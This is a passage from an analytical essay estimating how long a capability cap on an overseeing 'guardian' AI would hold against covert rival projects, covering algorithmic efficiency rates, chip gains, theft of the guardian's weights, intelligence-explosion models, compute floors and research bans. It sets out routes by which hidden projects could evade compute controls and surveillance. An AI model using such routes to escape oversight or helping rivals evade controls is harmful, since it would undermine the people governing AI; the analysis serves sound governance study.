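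If the controls fail, the rival also benefits from better hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. A project that replaced its chips every year on a constant budget would have an h of about 1.5, slightly above the 1.4 in the earlier example. The improvement comes in bursts, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024, then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A project that spent the same amount every year but kept its old chips would grow faster at first, reaching about 2.5 times its original capacity in the second year.

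Electricity may constrain a hidden site more than money does, because a rising power draw could reveal it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their power requirements doubled every 13 months. These rates imply about a third more computing per watt each year, so a site that kept its power use constant would have an h of about 1.3.

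### Copying a finished model

All these figures concern training, which a rival with a copy of the guardian could skip.

Developers use thousands of chips in training because the model has to process trillions of tokens within weeks or months. To run the model, they need only enough chips to hold its parameters in memory and produce text at a useful speed. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a cluster of a few chips to run.

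The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, according to the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, so the 16 chips that the draft agreement permits could hold one of these models with memory to spare. If those chips ran as efficiently as in training, which is optimistic, they could generate about a trillion tokens a year with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

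Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't think existing models are dangerous enough to need such control. Their agreement is meant to prevent anyone from training a more dangerous one. If such a model already existed, governments would have to watch the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it, which Barnett describes as substantially harder.

A guardian would create that problem from its first day, because it is a highly capable model whose weights its operators must store somewhere. A thief who copied them would reach parity immediately, whatever the values of C, K and g. The thief could run far fewer copies than the guardian's operators, but could train the stolen model further. A lone group with 16 chips could put 10²³ FLOP into that training in six months, which is the most the draft agreement would allow anyone to use to improve an existing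 model.

The overseers could not reliably undo a theft of the weights, because weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Barnett argues that nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. The same applies if an employee leaks the weights or a developer publishes a model close to the guardian's level. The formula's cap lifetime therefore holds only if the weights stay secret, and the overseers have to estimate the risk of a leak separately.

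A very large guardian would be somewhat harder for a thief to use. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos, a recent Anthropic model, might have 10 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 10 terabytes, the memory of about 125 H100s. That is far more than the lone group's 16 chips, but the well-funded group could run a dozen copies.

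## Calculating the cap's lifetime

Suppose the designers cap the guardian at a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with the best methods of the day. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and probably close to the largest training runs of 2026. Let K be the number of operations that a rival's chips can perform in a year. If the rival gets no new chips and the guardian fails at parity, the lifetime formula becomes

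T = ln(10²⁷ / K) / ln g

A lone group with 16 H100s has a K of 2 × 10²³, so it falls short by a factor of 5,000. At a g of 10, the cap lasts ln 5,000 / ln 10, or 3.7 years.

| Rival | FLOP in a year | Shortfall | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone group | 2 × 10²³ | 5,000 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Well-funded group | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
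| State programme, smaller | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| State programme, larger | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | None | None | None | None |

The uncertainty about g alone makes these figures very rough. MIRI's analysis gives an 80% range of 2 to 200, so the lone group could arrive after anything from 12.3 years (at g = 2) to 1.6 years (at g = 200). Small training runs have shown a rate of about 2, so the slow end would suit a lone group with no stronger model to learn from.

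The well-funded group's row requires less extrapolation than the lone group's, because it assumes a 50-fold fall in the compute needed rather than a 5,000-fold fall. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Epoch AI has measured a 100-fold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2, but has found no examples of much larger falls over any period.

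The table gives the date when a year of the rival's computing first becomes enough, so the finished model would come somewhat later. At a g of 10, the rival would finish soonest by waiting another four months for better methods and then training for five. The guardian's overseers shouldn't add those nine months to the cap's lifetime, because the guardian needs them to find and stop the project.

Extending the guardian's lead by enlarging it takes a great deal of computing. To stay ahead of the lone group for ten years at a g of 10, it would have to start from 2 × 10³³ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times what all the world's AI chips could have performed in a year at the end of 2025. Limiting the rival's computing is no easier. For a guardian of 10²⁷ FLOP to last ten years, the rival could use no more computing per year than one H100 performs in about four minutes.

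### New chips and a safety margin

If controls on chips fail, a rival that replaces its hardware every year on a constant budget gains about 50% more computing each year (h = 1.5). The guardian might also fail before parity, and a cautious designer could assume that it fails once a rival has a tenth of the compute for parity (m = 0.1). These are the lifetimes with the new chips, and then with both changes:

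| Rival | Assumptions | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone group | New chips | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Lone group | New chips and margin | 4.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Well-funded group | New chips | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Well-funded group | New chips and margin | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| State programme, smaller | New chips | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
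| State programme, smaller | New chips and margin | None | None | None |

Changing one input at a time, from a baseline with a g of 10, no new chips and no margin, shows which input matters most.

| Change | Lone group | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| g from 3 to 60 | 7.8 to 2.1 years | 3.6 to 1.0 years |
| Guardian's compute, rival's compute or m, tenfold either way | 4.7 to 2.7 years | 2.7 to 0.7 years |
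| h from 1 to 1.5 | 3.7 to 3.1 years | 1.7 to 1.4 years |

The rate of efficiency gain, g, has the largest effect on the cap's lifetime. The guardian's compute, the rival's compute and the point of failure share a row because a tenfold error in any of them changes the lifetime by the same amount, one year in either direction. Against the well-funded group, such an error has almost as large an effect as the full uncertainty about g. New chips have the smallest effect at the rate used here, but at a g of 3 they shorten the cap's lifetime against the lone group by two years, from 7.8.

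### Sudden jumps

All these lifetimes assume that g stays constant, but progress sometimes comes in large single steps. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared the 103 transformers in their data with 127 models of other designs and estimated that the transformer lowered loss by about 4.6%, after allowing for model size, training data and date. An older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The transformer alone accounts for about a fifth of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress at once.

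The more recent shift to reasoning models may have been as large an advance as the transformer. Epoch AI found that it improved results on some tests by at least as much.

A sudden 7.2-fold gain shortens a cap's lifetime by 1.8 years if g is 3, and by 0.9 years if g is 10. These reductions should not be subtracted from the figures in the table, because the measured rates already include past jumps. It is better to separate jumps from steady progress. Without the transformer's share, g drops from 3 to about 2.4. At that rate, the well-funded group needs 4.5 years if no new jump occurs, but only 2.2 years if one comes early. A constant g of 3 gives 3.6 years, which is 0.9 years too short in the first case and 1.4 years too long in the second.

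Jumps are less likely to average out over a shorter cap lifetime. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. If jumps of this size happen about once every seven years, there is roughly a 40% chance of at least one during a cap meant to last 3.7 years. But two events are weak evidence for a frequency, and a jump helps a hidden project only after the project learns about it. Google's researchers published the transformer, but a company might now keep such a discovery secret.

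### When AI does the research

A jump happens once, but progress could also keep accelerating if AI took over the work of improving AI. Tadepalli models the conditions for a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates even with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers.

The model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces on those tasks from a given amount of inference compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone lets AI do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all, so the supply of automated research labour doesn't grow.

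Both also have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures this by asking how many times each one doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For capability, the quantity that has to double is the most research anyone could do with unlimited efficiency, given the tasks that only people can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both answers are greater than one. With yearly growth rates expressed as natural logarithms, the central estimates are

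efficiency: 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.92 means efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, and the 0.86 means research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. In the second line, 1.93 is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software. The 1.31 comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks and implies each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The 0.39 reflects how poorly progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another.

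Efficiency is therefore barely above the threshold, while capability is well above it. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the first ratio would be about 2.7. Tadepalli's efficiency concerns running AI and the guardian's g concerns training it, so the two can differ, but they are likely to rise together. If they do, and a designer underestimates g, the rival would arrive sooner than expected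 even at the current rate, and the rate would also be more likely to increase than expected.

Forethought considers AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Its median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024. A yearly factor of 3 would become 3⁸, or about 6,600. The lone group would then need less than a year to catch up, however far behind it still was. If automation came a year after the cap, a lifetime of 7.8 years would shrink to 1.8. With Forethought's lowest speed-up, a factor of two, it would shrink to 4.4 years.

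It is less clear whether progress would keep accelerating after that. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates would increase efficiency 1,000-fold, enough to eliminate the well-funded group's shortfall and reduce the lone group's to a factor of five. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

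Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that software could improve so quickly without larger training runs. Most of the gains that researchers have traced in detail come from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which help mainly at large scale. People who model an intelligence explosion attribute such gains to research effort, but much of the benefit came from using more compute. With the number of chips fixed, automated researchers would lose that source of progress. They might also struggle to test new ideas, because many that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

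Ho thinks automated researchers could get around this by finding improvements that work at any size, or by writing better training data and practice problems. He suspects that such improvements are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them. He leans against a dramatic acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year of automated research. A gain that size would take the lone group past a 10²⁷ FLOP guardian by a factor of 20.

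Coordination may be another bottleneck. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard models assume more researchers always bring faster progress, with no upper limit. In Forethought's model, for example, doubling the number of automated researchers speeds up progress by about 23%, no matter how many there already are. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test changes in order. AI experiments also take time, and each often depends on the result of the one before. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is difficult for copies of one model with the same biases.

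In Trammell's account, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep pace with the number of automated researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, progress rises to a higher but steady rate. Nobody has measured which of these is likely. Automated researchers can share code and records instantly, so Trammell expects automation to begin with a large one-time improvement in coordination.

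These bottlenecks would affect a hidden project differently from a large company. A lone group with 16 chips could run so few automated researchers that it would have little trouble coordinating them, but it would also get little research done. An acceleration would probably have to start somewhere with far more chips and reach the group through publications, leaks or theft. A secret state programme could do the research itself. As the programme approached the guardian's level, its models could do more of the remaining work, so the last part of the gap might close much faster than the first.

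### The least compute that could be enough

Efficiency gains have to stop at some point. Goertzel's Nanny would rule for 200 years, and a threefold gain every year for that long would reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of about 10⁹⁵. At that rate, training a guardian that first took 10²⁷ FLOP would take less than one operation after 57 years, which is impossible. The calculation reaches this limit after 27 years if g is 10, and after about 15 if g is 60.

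Training an AI as capable as the guardian must take some minimum amount of compute, however efficient training becomes. A rival that can never perform that many operations will never catch up by training its own model. The lifetime of a cap meant to last for generations therefore depends less on g than on this minimum.

The usual starting point is the amount of computation a human brain does while it learns. Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, by consulting more than 30 experts and comparing several methods. One method counts the operations needed to imitate the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Another scales up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.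 Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure Forethought uses. Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The rivals could perform that much computation in the following times.

| Compute needed | Lone group | Well-funded group | State programme, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
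| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 18 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 5 years | 9 months |

A floor at 10²⁴ FLOP would delay only the lone group. At a g of 10, the compute needed would fall from 10²⁷ FLOP to the floor in three years, and the group would then have to train for five more, reaching the cap after eight years instead of 3.7. The 3.7-year figure thus assumes methods five times as efficient as human learning. The floor would not delay the well-funded group, which needs methods only a twentieth as efficient as human learning.

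A computer as powerful as the brain would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but a less powerful one might also be enough. Open Philanthropy compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use fewer.

Forethought lists reasons to expect that better designs than the brain exist. By the standards of language models, the brain has far too little training data for its size, with about 10¹⁴ connections and only about 10⁹ seconds of experience. If the scaling rule for language models also applied to brains, which it may not, a model could match a brain while using about 30,000 times less training compute. People also spend only part of their time learning things relevant to a given job. Brain signals travel slowly, and a brain can't reuse the same connections in different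 places, as a program can.

Altogether, Forethought estimates that learning could become between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times as efficient as a human's. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by the lower factor gives 10²⁰, which one H100 could perform in three days, and dividing by the higher gives 10¹⁴, which would take it a quarter of a second. But these factors describe how much more capable an AI could become with a fixed amount of compute. Forethought thinks the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by much less, and that it's impossible to train a human-level AI with the compute of a single pass through GPT-4.

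*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software could improve by a factor of about 10¹³. The estimate starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and includes expected gains beyond the brain's efficiency. It gives the other estimate little independent support, because Davidson worked on both and they use much the same reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author called the figures for these limits especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the published range.

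The floor may also be higher than 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure for a human lifetime leaves out evolution's contribution, although the genome can hold only about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which limits how much knowledge it could pass on. The figure also describes an ordinary person, while a guardian would be more capable. Forethought's rough rule is that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so a guardian 100 points above the human level would need ten times as much computation, or 10²⁵ FLOP.

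Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress from such estimates, also objects that if a lifetime's computation were nearly enough, developers could probably have trained a transformative AI years ago. The largest training run of 2019 already used about 10²³ FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes her objection and replies that the brain uses a different kind of learning algorithm, so the failure of older methods shows little about how much computation the right one would need. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a low floor matters only if someone discovers the algorithm.

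Steven Byrnes's guess would put the floor much lower, at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lone group could do that much computation in five days. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute looks about ten million times lower in brains than in AI models. If AI could be trained with a similar ratio, almost any group with enough chips to run a model at the guardian's level could also train one.

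Even a high floor would give only temporary protection if rivals could keep buying better chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of the current kind could still become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Using the same electricity as 16 H100s do today, a lone group could then perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year and reach a floor of 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half years instead of 500. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information, would allow a total efficiency improvement of about three million times, and reversible computing might go beyond that.

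None of these estimates is a good reason to expect a floor that would protect a guardian for 200 years. Without a floor, the lone group's 5,000-fold shortfall would last that long only if the compute needed fell by no more than about 4% a year and the group got no better chips. Every measured rate is faster, including the 1.1-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli uses for improvements that work at any scale. Holding progress to 4% a year would almost certainly require restrictions on algorithmic research.

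## Deciding whether algorithmic research must be restricted

Few people would want a capped guardian in charge for 200 years, and the case for restricting research is less clear if the guardian is in charge for only years or decades. Most of the debate is about treaties to limit training compute, and supporters of these treaties disagree about whether to limit research too. Many of their arguments also apply to a guardian, but some change once the world's most capable AI has stopped improving.

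### Why limits on chips may not be enough

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement with the 16-chip limit, concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They see no alternative, because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They fear that further research could bring steady gains, sudden leaps, and methods outside deep learning, which is the training of large networks of adjustable parameters that current AI depends on.

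Steady gains shrink the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about 14 months at a g of 10. Eventually inspectors would have to watch consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

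If a treaty weakened steadily, its members would have plenty of warning, but a leap like the transformer might give them very little. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a discovery that makes much better use of inference or further training, because people could apply it to existing models. Methods outside deep learning might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect them.

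Barnett concludes that if governments later decided to restrain AI, holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, ideally narrow ones. Barnett also classifies the ways governments could lose control by how easily they could recover. They could fix a chip-monitoring system that someone had learned to fool, but algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

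Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made a similar argument in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky wrote that the leading developers cannot remove the danger by agreeing not to build AGI, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Weaker and weaker groups would become able to build it. Abstaining only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software stop improving worldwide. The same objection applies to a capability cap, which is a form of abstaining.

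### Whether the largest developers would still come first

Opponents of research limits can answer that whoever has the most compute still reaches each new capability first, as both *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and Pilz and colleagues argue. Governments that control the large clusters would then have time to prepare defences.

However, if a capped guardian holds every other AI below its own level, law-abiding developers stop advancing. The first project to pass the cap would be one the guardian had failed to find, and nobody would have studied the new capability beforehand.

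Stopping the leader slows its followers somewhat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts and a rival that continues. The rival advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows, which it does at a rate proportional to the gap between them. In the paper's main scenario, 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so a rival that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

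Gan also shows why this protection weakens. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so if the rival broke the pause after both sides had respected it for two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Limiting either source of its progress would slow the rival. With Gan's parameters, it would need about 20 months instead of 12 if it learned nothing from the leader, and about 16 if its own research ran at half speed. Gan chose these parameters for illustration, and they describe a rival state close behind the leader, not a small hidden project.

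A weaker version of the opponents' argument still holds. The overseers could let a few supervised laboratories keep testing new methods on large clusters. If g is 10, a laboratory with a hundred times a lone group's compute would find that it could train a model at the guardian's level two years before the group could. This would give the overseers time to react, but they would also have to protect another capable model from theft.

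Scher and colleagues doubt that early warning would be enough. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be able to strike before defenders are ready.

### What a ban would cost

Goertzel's Nanny is meant to give researchers more time to work on AI safety. Much of that work involves experiments on capable AI systems, and some of the results also make AI more capable. A ban broad enough to stop every gain in capability could therefore stop safety research too.

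Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the plan puts the odds of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that makes no exception for safety research, and 95% if governments manage the ten years well and direct research towards safety. These are personal guesses by someone with a stake in the plan. They suggest that even a clumsy restriction could be much better than none, but that it would miss more than half the benefit of a well-managed one.

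Delay has risks too, which Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

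Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A 0.1% yearly risk adds up to about 18% over Goertzel's 200 years, unless the guardian reduced the yearly risk.

Carlsmith worries more about what enforcing a research ban would require. Chip factories and large data centres are easy to spot, but a few people with modest computers can work on an algorithm. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out such projects "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than anything needed to control compute. An international authority strong enough to enforce the ban could also concentrate power dangerously, especially if one country built it on military dominance.

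Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and chips, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through shared control between states, narrow legal powers and transparency. They add that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research.

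This reply compares a ban with an unrestrained race, but a working guardian would already have stopped the race, along with most of the risk that a company's owners would seize power through superintelligence. The guardian would also have worldwide surveillance, and extending it from data centres to researchers' conversations might take little new equipment. But extending it would remove one of the few remaining checks on whoever controlled the guardian.

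Limits on what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI is safe. A defender of Plan A raised this in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, in reply to a commenter who wanted penalties for spreading new methods. The commenter answered that more published research would not persuade anyone who had studied the question and still doubted the danger.

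### How long restraint has to last

Carlsmith supports restraining AI development but considers algorithmic progress one of the biggest uncertainties about whether restraint can work. At the rate Carlsmith uses, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months (g = 2.8). A rogue group with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would then catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith concludes that a pause lasting decades could fail because research is hard to limit. Controls on compute alone would probably hold for at least a few years, which Carlsmith thinks would be the most valuable years for safety research.

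Barnett and Carlsmith disagree less than Barnett's pessimistic "few months" suggests. Barnett allows for a g as high as 60, at which the same two groups would catch up in about seven and 13 months. They also apply different standards, since Barnett is concerned with holding back AI progress in general, while Carlsmith considers how long governments could be reasonably confident that nobody had built an AI capable of ending the world.

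A deeper disagreement is about how to use the time. Carlsmith hopes AI systems can quickly do much of the safety research. Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares think the problem is too hard for people as they are, and would enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changes to biological brains. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for the safety research an irresponsible gamble, and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. Anyone who agrees with them has much more reason to restrict algorithmic research than someone who shares Carlsmith's hopes.

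### How much time a restriction buys

The benefit of a restriction depends on how much research would continue despite it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level if an agreement like the draft made the work illegal. Scher reasons that most people and companies obey the law, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

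Less effort means slower progress, but not necessarily in proportion. Let s be the share of research effort that remains, and let λ measure how strongly progress depends on effort. If the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor scales with s to the power λ, the new factor g′ is given by

ln g′ = s^λ × ln g

With λ = 1, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the logarithmic rate. With λ = 0.5, it produces almost a third, because the first researchers to leave were contributing less than the average. If g starts at 10 and 10% of the effort remains, g′ is 1.26 with λ = 1 and 2.1 with λ = 0.5.

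If the rival gets no new chips, the cap's lifetime becomes

T′ = T / s^λ

For the lone group with 16 H100s, the lifetime rises from 3.7 years to 37 years with λ = 1, or to about 12 years with λ = 0.5.

There is little evidence about λ. Gan assumes a value of 0.5, which means research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. This value applies to the compute used in research, whereas Scher's guess also covers people and money. λ could be lower than 0.5, since Forethought's figure of a 23% speed-up from doubling the number of researchers implies a value of 0.3.

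The table gives cap lifetimes for a guardian that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, with an original g of 10 and 10% of the research effort remaining.

| Rival | No restriction | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone group | 3.7 years | 37 years | 12 years | 7.4 years |
| Well-funded group | 1.7 years | 17 years | 5.4 years | 3.4 years |
| State programme, smaller | 0.9 years | 9 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
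| State programme, larger | None | None | None | None |

If only 1% of the effort remained, the lone group would need 370 years with λ = 1, 37 years with λ = 0.5, or 15 years with λ = 0.3. A restriction would therefore extend the cap's lifetime greatly under some plausible assumptions but by only a few years under others. Because it multiplies the lifetime the cap already had, it doesn't help against a rival that can match the guardian on the first day.

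A research ban also depends on chip controls. If the lone group could upgrade its hardware every year and gain 50% more computing power each time, a cap that would have lasted 37 years would last 13, and one that would have lasted 12 years would last 7.5. Even if algorithmic progress stopped, better chips would let the group catch up with the guardian in 21 years.

The timing of a restriction matters almost as much. Suppose research continues at the old rate for a year after the designers set the cap, perhaps because governments are still negotiating. The lone group's shortfall would drop from 5,000 to 500. If a restriction then cut effort to 10%, the cap would last 28 years in total with λ = 1, compared with 37 without the delay. With λ = 0.5, it would last 9.5 years instead of 12. Unused ideas from before the ban would have a similar effect, because a hidden project could still apply published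 methods that nobody had yet combined.

### What the calculation leaves out

Scher's guess is about total effort, and a hidden project may not shrink proportionally. A law deters companies and universities more than it deters a secret state programme, whose staff are following orders, so the remaining 1–10% could consist largely of the projects the guardian most needs to stop. But people who work in secret cannot easily share results. If ten isolated projects divided the remaining 10% equally, each would have only 1% of the former effort.

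A sudden algorithmic advance saves a rival more time when steady progress is slow. At an unrestricted g of 10, a gain as large as the transformer's saves less than a year. It saves 2.7 years if a restriction cuts g to 2.1, and 8.6 years if g is 1.26. Fewer researchers should make fewer such discoveries, but a single one could still undo much of the protection, and a longer-lasting cap leaves more time for someone to make it.

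The guess also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI to take over much of it, possibly all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. AI systems that do research are easy to copy, can't be deterred by the threat of prison, and are harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. A hidden project with a capable enough model could increase its research effort while everyone else's fell. Barnett therefore thinks that limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate the work. Scher and colleagues would stop development before that point, but a highly capable guardian might already have reached it, and anyone who stole its weights would get a finished model that could also do research.

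Finally, λ may not be the same for every kind of research. Small improvements may slow in proportion to the drop in the number of people looking for them, while an approach outside deep learning might depend on one or two unusual people whom the ban never reached.

### How wide the restriction should be

A ban on all machine-learning research would leave the fewest gaps. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the commenter who wanted limits on spreading new methods said it would be even better to dissolve the AI laboratories and make it illegal to fund AI research or train researchers. A ban that wide might bring effort closer to 1% than to 10%. At λ = 0.5, the cap would last 37 years against the lone group with effort at 1%, compared with 12 years at 10%.

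But it would affect far more people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, while millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It would also stop most AI safety experiments, as well as research that poses little danger to a guardian, such as work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

The draft agreement covers only research that advances general capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its restrictions apply to

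- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training across many small sites, or of evading the limits on compute;
- better AI chips, and better ways of making them.

An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. It could extend these controls to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Applied research would stay legal, and Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI would be negligible.

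The boundary may be hard to draw, because a method developed for one purpose can be useful for many others. Google's researchers, for example, presented the transformer as a way to translate between languages. One critic of Plan A, which also relies on regulators to slow algorithmic progress, imagined a company publishing a method that made its product smoother to use but also made the AI slightly smarter. By the time regulators had understood and debated the change, rivals in other countries would have copied it. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold. Halving the logarithmic rate of progress would extend the time the cap lasts against the lone group from 3.7 to 7.4 years.

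A ban on publication alone would let companies continue their research but keep it from spreading. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A ban that only delayed each discovery's spread would extend the cap's life by the length of the delay. If the ban kept most discoveries from ever reaching a hidden project, the gain could be much larger.

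Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make AI companies publish their training code and algorithms, so that outsiders could check each other's work and no company could profit for long from a secret method. Plan A accepts that the algorithms would leak to covert projects. Regulators would slow algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. According to one commenter, a member of the team later agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since the chance to publish also motivates researchers.

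*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this openness with two more secretive policies. One would let a select group of auditors study the algorithms in isolation and send out agreed safety information, while the other would let them send out almost nothing. The estimates below are the Plan A team's, except for the last column, which applies the leaked shares to the lone group at a g of 10, assuming the group does no research of its own.

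| Policy | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get | Cap lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 67% | 90% | 5.5 years |
| Filtered reports | 47% | 40% | 7.9 years |
| Near-total secrecy | 14% | 0% | 26 years |

Openness about algorithmic research suits a plan in which supervised developers keep building better models, because a covert project then has to catch up with models that keep improving. A capped guardian's capabilities are fixed, so it gains little from new methods and loses part of its lead whenever one leaks. Secrecy therefore matters more for a capped guardian than for Plan A. The guardian's overseers could still publish everything about its safety that would not help anyone build a rival.

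The narrowest option is to restrict only large experiments. The guardian would partly achieve this just by controlling large clusters, and researchers without them would struggle to tell which ideas hold up at scale. But Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Such work would fit within the draft agreement's 16-chip limit, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

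If a limit on large experiments blocked the other half, and all the innovations were equally valuable, g would fall from 10 to about 3.2 and the lone group would need 7.4 years. The limit would probably delay the group less than this, because the blocked half would include more of the methods that only help large training runs, which a lone group can do without. The group also doesn't need to know whether an idea works at a scale thousands of times larger than its own.

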